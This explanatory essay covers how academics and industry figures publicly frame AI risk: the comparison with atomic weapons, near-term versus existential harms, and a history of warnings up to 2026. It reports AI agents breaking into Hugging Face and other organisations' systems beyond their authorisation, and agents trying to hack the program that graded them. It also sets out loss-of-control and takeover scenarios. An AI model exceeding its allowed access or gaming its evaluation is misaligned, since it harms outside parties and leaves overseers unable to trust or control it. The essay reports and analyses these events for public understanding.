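# How academic experts speak to the public about AI risk: the comparison with atomic weapons and the dispute over which risks come first

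## What do experts dispute when they speak to the public about AI risk?

The public debate about AI risk is about what harm artificial intelligence could do and what governments should do to prevent it. University researchers play a large part in it. Some developed the methods behind today's systems, while others study work, ethics or war. The debate has roots in the 1940s. It grew much louder in September 2026, after two researchers, one at the AI company Anthropic and one who had just resigned from it, wrote that AI could kill all humans.

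On 15 September Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told the news agency AFP that taming AI was an international challenge, "a bit like nuclear weapons". He asked for treaties and institutions to govern it (*'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, The Straits Times). Seven weeks later Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, told the news site Axios that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse. But he said the focus on existential risk (the possibility of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) was crowding out things already on their way, such as AI's effect on jobs (Mills 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

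In the two interviews, Bengio described what sort of problem AI is and Mollick complained about the agenda, so they were not quite on opposite sides of one argument. Mollick did not deny that AI could be as dangerous as a weapon. Bengio did not ask anyone to forget about unemployment, and he called the destruction of humanity "an extreme", adding that the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious too.

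The experts dispute both how to describe the danger and which danger policymakers should address first. Mollick, too, has a view on how to describe it. In WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), he compared AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology. Such a technology is used throughout the economy, with good and bad effects. Someone could accept his comparison and reject his priorities, or the reverse.

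### Why the two disputes need separate answers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI companies, wanted an AI agency modeled on the nuclear one, but to deal with present harms. In 2023 Marcus and Reuel, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, called for global governance to deal with "bias, misinformation or worse". An article from CIRSD, a think tank on international relations, lists him and the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury among those who wanted the agency to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear power and inspects for diversion to weapons. When extinction warnings filled the news in September 2026, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI is already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters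 worse.

Three years separate those statements, so he may simply have changed his mind. The international relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg expresses both ideas in a single article, *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*. He recalls the 1939 letter in which Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium bombs, and he attributes the parallel with AI to others without disputing it. He then asks readers to consider the loss of entry-level jobs before the extreme scenarios.

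In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Emilia Javorsky rejects the nuclear comparison but does not play down the danger. She accuses the leading companies of an arms race that will escalate AI's harms faster than anything in history. Other experts reject both the comparison and the urgency. In Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), the security scholars Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis found no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI and objected that fear of catastrophe was drawing effort away from known risks.

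Experts complain of "distraction" in both disputes, which adds to the confusion. Afina and Lewis say that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also study security, object instead to the comparison with atomic weapons. They argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that a nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

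### Frames and analogies

Much of the dispute over description is about framing. In *Framing*, the political scientist Robert Entman (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in order to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. Communication scholars still rely on this definition.

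His example is the cold war frame. American journalists who used it picked out foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended that the United States support the other side. They could do this without saying anything false, but their readers heard less about the other issues in each war.

That omission matters for AI, because drawing attention to one aspect of a thing draws it away from others. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent preferred it. The finding does not apply directly to AI, because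 Kahneman and Tversky held the facts constant, whereas experts who frame AI differently often believe different facts. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text may not affect how readers think.

An analogy is a comparison that can do the work of an argument. The form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets it out, has three steps:

1. Two things are alike in certain known respects.
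2. The first has some further feature.
3. So, plausibly, the second has that feature too, or one like it.

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a compound similar in structure to morphine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Only morphine had done that before. He conjectured that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects. The analogy gave him a reason to test the compound on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans, and the tests confirmed his conjecture.

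A chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares AI with atomic weapons. Both pose catastrophic risks, both are dual use (people can turn them to peaceful or harmful ends), and both emerged amid rivalry between great powers. They differ in that AI is general purpose and lacks heavy regulation. Such a list does not support any conclusion until someone specifies what they want to infer about AI, because a similarity that suggests AI could kill a great many people may not suggest that inspectors could control it.

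In practice, a limited analogy easily becomes a general frame. Bengio likened AI to nuclear weapons in one respect, as a challenge for the international community. The headline of Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel* shortened this to "Is like nuclear weapons" (translated from Norwegian), so people who read only the headline missed the qualification. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead group AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

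### What the experts are worried about

"AI risk" covers very different events, and two experts who disagree about it may have different events in mind.

*Present harms* are the ethical, economic and social damage that AI already does or will probably do soon, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and surveillance.

*Misuse* means a person, group or state uses a working system to do harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is best known for warning about machines that escape human control. But in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), he judged human misuse the higher risk "in the next year or two". The worst forms of misuse involve disease. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, described a scenario in which humans, with AI's help, oversee and carry out an attack with novel pathogens on several places at once.

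*Accidents* happen when something that people depend on fails, even if no one intends harm and no system works against its operators. In the Los Angeles Times article *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Chan point to past disruptions from ordinary software glitches, which exposed how much the digital world relies on a few providers.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. This does not require malice either, since humans might only be in the way of the system's goal. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that take actions on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without OpenAI's authorisation. Bengio regards this sort of autonomous action as the central threat.

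These categories overlap because misuse, accidents and loss of control are kinds of cause, while "present harms" refers to timing. A criminal who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner, for example, is misusing AI and doing a present harm. The categories also don't determine how large a harm is. The Hugging Face breach involved a failure of control but killed nobody, while an engineered pathogen would be misuse and could be a catastrophic risk, which means death or disruption on the scale of a pandemic or a major war. Other people group the risks differently. In a passage that appears in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed serious economic disruption together with loss of control and misuse, rather than contrasting economic damage with the gravest dangers.

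### Near-term and speculative

People who prioritize present harms often contrast "near-term" risks with "speculative" ones, as if the two words were opposites. But "near-term" describes when a harm would happen, while "speculative" describes the evidence for it, meaning how well anyone understands the way it would come about and how firmly anyone can say that it will. There are four combinations, because both near-term and long-term risks can be either speculative or well supported by evidence.

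| | Fairly well understood | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Now or soon** | Discrimination by automated systems | AI agents that take over much of the internet |
| **Later, or only if something changes** | AI with a part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | A superintelligent system that kills by means nobody has foreseen |

The usual contrast between present harms and speculative future ones leaves out risks that may be close but are disputed. In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the internet in a matter of months and do billions of dollars' worth of damage. Some experts find the idea far-fetched, according to the Los Angeles Times article, but if Amodei is right, the danger is very close. Job loss is partly similar. Mollick counts an effect on jobs among the things already bound to happen, but how many jobs will be affected, and whose, is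 still a forecast.

The clearest example of a distant but well-understood harm comes from outside AI. Computers that store the time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds will run out of numbers on 19 January 2038, and engineers know exactly when this will happen and how to fix it. The nearest equivalent in the AI debate is nuclear launch, where the route to harm is clear but the date is unknown. RAND's researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because strict safeguards protect the command systems. They said they would change their minds if AI models were given a place in the chain of decision, or if there were unauthorised access to it.

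Russell's gravest scenario belongs in the last category. He stresses that existential fears are not about current systems, and says that people are no more able to list a superintelligent system's methods than chimpanzees are to list ours. This admission is honest, but it makes his claim hard to test.

The size of a risk is separate from its timing. Inkstick's *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near Term AI Risks Is a False Dichotomy* describes the absence of an international agreement on AI in nuclear weapons as an existential danger that exists now. This is in tension with RAND's confidence in the safeguards. Because the disagreement is about present conditions, neither side can settle it by calling the other speculative.

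The distinction matters because a government can legislate straight away against a harm that officials understand well, while a harm that is close but uncertain first calls for quick testing and monitoring. Judgements about evidence also go out of date. When Afina and Lewis described many of the concerns as hypothetical in June 2023, nobody could point to a swarm of agents that had broken into another company. People now can, although they still disagree about whether such a breach could lead to human extinction.

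### Who speaks, and through which channels

Machine-learning researchers such as Bengio have the most obvious standing to speak about AI risk. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* introduces him as the most cited scientist alive. His citations are good evidence that he understands neural networks, but weaker evidence that he understands treaties. Marcus makes a harsher version of this point about company researchers, doubting their expertise in how the world works.

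A speaker's field gives some indication of what he or she will emphasise but does not reliably predict the conclusion. Security scholars such as Horowitz and Lewis know about weapons and arms control, and social scientists such as Mollick study what happens when firms and workers adopt a technology. Ethicists tend to start from rights. Peter Kirchschlaeger of the University of Lucerne, in Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight*, proposes a United Nations agency that would keep AI systems peaceful and make them respect human rights. Khlaaf (2023), an engineer who specialises in safety, takes up the nuclear model of regulation in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* but calls the risk of extinction hypothetical and unproven.

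The format also affects what experts say. An open letter needs many signatories, so its wording tends to be short and general. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives asked the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, but they didn't explain how AI could cause extinction. A letter can be more specific. Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat* reports that more than 100 experts signed a letter in September 2026 urging companies to have human evaluators watch for systems that deviate from their instructions.

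Experts have room to express reservations in opinion articles. In *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, the physicist Oh, a former president of Seoul National University, offers nuclear arms control as a precedent but also explains why the same approach may fail for AI, since private companies build it and data centres are much harder to monitor than enrichment plants. Newsletters have no editor to moderate the tone. The blogger Scott Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker exchanged open letters in October 2026, and in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

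Interviews reach the most people, but they give the speaker the least control because someone else chooses the questions, the cuts and the headline. Less famous academics also get a hearing in interviews, such as the University of St. Thomas ethicist who called for an independent regulator in MPR News' *St. Thomas AI ethics expert* (2026). When experts testify, legislators can press them for details; Bengio and Russell both testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Assessment reports, such as RAND's, reach far fewer readers directly. They have space to state conditions, though newspaper summaries can easily drop a phrase like "at present".

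## How have researchers warned the public about AI since the 1940s?

### Scientists on their own, 1947 to 1976

The oldest text in this history is a letter about missiles by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which The Atlantic printed in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. During the Second World War, Wiener had worked on predicting the path of an aircraft so that gunners could hit it. In the letter, he refused to give a researcher at an aircraft company a copy of his wartime report. He wrote that guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He thought the makers of the atomic bomb had shown how scientists end up handing unlimited power to the people they trust least. Many of those makers were by then campaigning for international control of the bomb. Wiener announced that he would not publish work that could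 do damage in the hands of militarists, but he made no demand of any government. Albert Einstein praised the refusal, and the physicist Louis Ridenour argued against it.

Wiener's 1960 article in Science, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, is much closer to today's debate. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that improved with practice until it could beat him. Wiener inferred that a machine can act in ways its designer doesn't understand, and that because it works faster than people do, they may notice a mistake too late to stop it. He imagined a machine that learns from war games when to fire missiles. If the rules for scoring a victory differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win under those rules while sacrificing the nation's survival. He asked scientists to imagine the consequences of their machines before it was too late, and to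 make sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted.

Samuel replied in the same journal four months later that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. But Wiener's example of a war machine didn't depend on the machine having a will. The problem was that it did exactly what its makers had told it to do.

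I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing, supplied the other half of the modern argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

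I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" wrongly predicted that such a machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. The paper was not really a warning. It opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, and the danger appears only in the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

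In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. It dismayed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can. He wanted researchers to avoid replacing people in work that requires respect, understanding and love, and to avoid applications with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. He also suspected that speech recognition would serve government surveillance. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book moralistic and incoherent in a review titled *An Unreasonable Book*. Weizenbaum did not claim that machines would escape control, and his successors are the researchers who now put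 present harms first.

### Sceptics and the first open letters, 2009 to 2016

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, examined long-term fears about AI. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, brought together a panel of leading researchers at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering. The panelists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. They also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. This first collective message from AI researchers on the subject was largely reassuring, and it came three years before neural networks began to win the field's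 big competitions.

The next prominent warning came mostly from physicists. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek joined Stuart Russell in an article for The Independent tied to the science-fiction film *Transcendence*. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Its effects would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all. They said the world was responding as if a superior alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in a few decades and we had simply replied that we would leave the lights on. They asked only for more serious research on the subject than a few small non-profit institutes were doing.

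The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, then organised two open letters in 2015. The January letter, signed by thousands of researchers and others, asked for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". An attached research agenda covered topics from labour markets and the legal liability of driverless cars to the control of superintelligent machines. The wording was mild enough for people with very different fears to sign. But Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that year that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

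The July letter was far more specific. Its signatories said that weapons able to choose and attack targets without human intervention were feasible within years, not decades, and asked for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. They called such weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, but stressed that, unlike nuclear arms, these would need no rare materials, so every major military could mass-produce them cheaply.

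By 2016, newspapers regularly reported that "experts" feared superintelligence. To test this, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked 193 fellows of the AAAI when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 answered. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence: an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Etzioni reported the results that September in MIT Technology Review, in an article headed *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

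| When will superintelligence arrive? | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 percent placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also criticised an earlier survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller for relying on small, unrepresentative groups, such as people attending conferences on human-level AI.

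Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered in the same magazine six weeks later, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection, which is hard to rebut, was that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Russell was one of the 80 respondents to Etzioni's survey, and he had ticked "more than 25 years". They cited the survey that Etzioni distrusted, in which over half the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or very badly for humanity. To Etzioni's complaint that the pessimists ignored AI's benefits, they replied that an engineer who studies reactor meltdowns is not ignoring cheap electricity. They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard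 conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

Etzioni's data supported the claim that few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence soon, but not the broader claim in his headline. No respondent chose the option that superintelligence would arrive within ten years. That period ended in September 2026 without superintelligence by Bostrom's demanding definition, though by then the leading companies believed they could be close to automating their own research.

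### Pause, extinction, prohibition: 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others signed the letter, which asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't. It cited propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. No laboratory stopped. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for their research on the harms of language models, objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and passed over workers whom companies were already exploiting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades,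 thought six months was much too little. Amodei, whose company would have had to pause, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the dangers of such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

News of Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind probably reached more people than the letter did. Hinton had helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks, and in May 2023 he told The New York Times that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In June, Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over was "preposterously ridiculous".

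A one-sentence statement at the end of that May listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Nautilus, its signatories included Hinton and Bengio as well as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was the shortest of the collective texts and the least demanding, since calling the reduction of this risk "a global priority" committed nobody to any measure. Executives who had not signed the pause letter could therefore sign this statement.

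In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, this time alongside the political strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former US national security adviser, Susan Rice. Russell said it was a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. His description is milder than the word "prohibition", but it does reflect the condition attached. The heads of the three companies did not sign.

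### July 2026: the Rome declaration and the break-ins

From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at the Vatican for an assembly on AI and nuclear war. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reported that they included Nobel laureates in several fields, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Over a dozen laureates signed the resulting text in Rome, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026). A similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier had focused on nuclear war. It asked for human control over any AI involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, UChicago News reported.

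The Rome signatories wrote that the world, already in a nuclear arms race, was "embarking on an equally dangerous AI race". They also warned that AI makes nuclear weapons themselves more dangerous by shortening the time for human judgement in a crisis, helping cyberattacks and spreading false information between rivals. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) treats even mass job loss as a danger to peace, because it may sharpen competition between nuclear-armed states.

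They asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. They also said no organisation should begin fully automated recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's chain of machines designing better machines, unless people could monitor and halt it. They called on governments and companies to build the verification needed for a coordinated slowdown, and on nuclear-armed states to negotiate the elimination of their arsenals within an agreed period. Clarke quotes a reply from Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point but said its value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules.

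In the week after the assembly, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into parts of Hugging Face's live systems during an internal test of hacking skill. Anthropic then disclosed that three versions of its model Claude had got into the systems of three organisations after a configuration error gave the models internet access (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Both companies paused some of their tests (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Altman said in a podcast interview that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" (AFP, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026).

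On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Altman did not sign, though OpenAI endorsed the letter.

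The employees wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development, in case anyone needed them. News reports blurred this request, and AFP described it as a petition to help slow the release of advanced models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considered the distinction between developing the tools and slowing down deliberate and skilful, because people who thought it too early to slow down could still sign. He also noted that the letter did not spell out the existential threats. Clarke called the request vague. Both descriptions seem right to some degree, and the January 2015 letter had gained its long list of names in much the same way.

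### September 2026

The alarm in September had been building inside the companies for months. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that less careful rivals would overtake it. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. On Sunday 6 September Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and for governments to make international coordination a top priority, NDTV reports. In an earlier resignation, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February with a letter about a world in peril, according to Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*.

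Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on the evening of 8 September in the United States. Reports disagree about the date because posts in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) are timestamped just after midnight on the 9th. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. According to Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ*, he told The Wall Street Journal that in the faster scenarios the situation could be out of control by the end of 2027. He thought preventing a global race might require costly measures, including a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. On Fox News the next day, he contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, saying that people know how to control nuclear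 weapons but do not yet know how to control AI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Many headlines reported the number without his next post, in which he said that the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces that post. The estimate was his own, not a company forecast, and other researchers put the risk far lower.

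Others joined in over the next two days. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying at about 50 percent. David Krueger, a professor at the Montreal institute Mila, apologised to people who were only now learning that AI could kill them. Nautilus, which collected several of these posts, suggests that Coxon, Hubinger and Irving were among the first to predict that humanity could end so soon. That may be true of scientists with a large audience, but in April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors had already published *AI 2027*, a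 scenario with one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone by about 2030.

Coxon's thread had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Coxon had anticipated the suspicion that the warning was marketing. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. That is decent evidence of his sincerity, though it doesn't show that his forecast is right. He later admitted finding it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

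Hinton and Bengio, the two best-known academics, responded differently. Hinton told BBC Newsnight that week that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos that a system could cause just by talking to people. Bengio argued for treaties in his AFP interview of 15 September and gave no number. More than 100 experts signed their letter about human evaluators the same month.

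Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, after two things had convinced him that the industry must slow down. AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident made him fear that a swarm could seize the internet, and he thought that a more capable one with similar faults might do so in 6 to 12 months. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. His tone had changed since January, when he urged people to avoid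 "doomerism" and accused some people who had given earlier warnings of calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Mowshowitz complained about this at the time in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the proposal, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times treated the proposal as an American attempt to hold China back.

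President Trump replied on Monday 14 September with six posts. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him by telephone during a podcast that there was too much alarmism. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to mock their business sense, but the question supports their credibility, because people do not usually invent dangers when the resulting regulation could bankrupt them.

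Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, criticized Amodei on different grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting companies set the pace of AI development. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection stands even if Amodei is sincere. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, doubted the danger itself. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he called the arguments science fiction that helps the laboratories recruit.

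By November Hinton was describing the summer's break-ins as AI's Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that served as a warning. He told The Guardian that AI's Chernobyl might come that year or the next, as a worldwide power cut or a week without payment systems, and might finally bring world leaders to their senses. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he also said he was not a doomer. Hinton was using Chernobyl as a forecast, whereas Dafoe and Russell had used it ten years earlier to argue that it is unwise to call a powerful technology riskless.

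### What changed between 1947 and 2026

| Year | Who spoke | What they asked for | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener | Care over the purposes given to machines | None given |
| 1965 | Good | Early construction of an ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2000 |
| 2009 | AAAI panel | Research, and reassurance of the public | Radical outcomes unlikely |
| 2014 | Three physicists and Russell | More research | Decades, by analogy |
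| March 2023 | Researchers and business figures | A pause of at least six months | None given |
| October 2025 | Researchers and public figures | A conditional prohibition | Companies aim for superintelligence in the coming decade |
| July 2026 | Company employees | Tools for setting the pace | Automated AI research may be close |
| September 2026 | Coxon | Possibly a temporary ban on improving models | Everyone could die by 2030 |
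| September 2026 | Amodei | Evaluators, then coordinated limits | A swarm could seize the internet in 6 to 12 months |

The biggest change is that people inside AI companies now speak first. Wiener and Weizenbaum were professors criticising work that they declined to do. In September 2026 company employees and executives raised the alarm, and professors such as Hinton, Bengio and Karpf responded. The employees know more about unreleased systems than any outsider does, but they also have shares, careers and rivals, so their motives are open to question in a way that Wiener's never were.

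The requests have become more practical over time, but not always stronger. Wiener asked for imagination and the physicists asked for research, whereas the texts of 2026 deal with inspection, verification and the conditions under which companies could slow down together. The employees of July 2026 asked for less than the signatories of 2023 or 2025 had, and they gained the support of companies that had refused a pause.

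Experts now give timelines in years rather than decades, but the dates in the table are for different events. Good predicted the construction of a machine, Coxon the possible death of everyone, and Amodei a survivable attack on the internet. Amodei's prediction is the easiest to check because his range of 6 to 12 months covers March to September 2027.

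## What does comparing AI's danger with that of atomic weapons establish?

People who cite the atomic bomb to warn about AI argue for four different conclusions. Some say that AI could kill as many people as the bomb. Others conclude that confident denials of the danger deserve little trust, that developers should calculate the risk before proceeding, or that scientists who see the danger have a duty to speak. Each argument relies on a different episode of nuclear history, so each should be assessed separately.

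### Could AI kill as many people?

On 15 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a US senator from Vermont, told a reporter that the potential danger of AI was "probably greater than nuclear weapons". He was about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20 years in prison for offenders. The reporter pointed out that people who illegally develop nuclear weapons face the same sentence, and Sanders called the analogy appropriate, according to CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*. Coxon had gone at least as far the week before, writing in his resignation post that no other human activity is this dangerous, according to the translation in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. Elon Musk had already posted in 2014 that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to Denver7, a Colorado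 television station.

The argument behind such statements runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons are among the gravest dangers people have created, because they could kill a large share of humanity.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI could kill as many people, or more.
3. So AI is at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

The conclusion claims more than the premises support. "Dangerous" covers both severity (how bad an event would be) and probability (how likely it is), and the premises concern only severity. Risk analysts often combine the two by multiplying them:

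expected deaths = probability of the event × deaths if it happens

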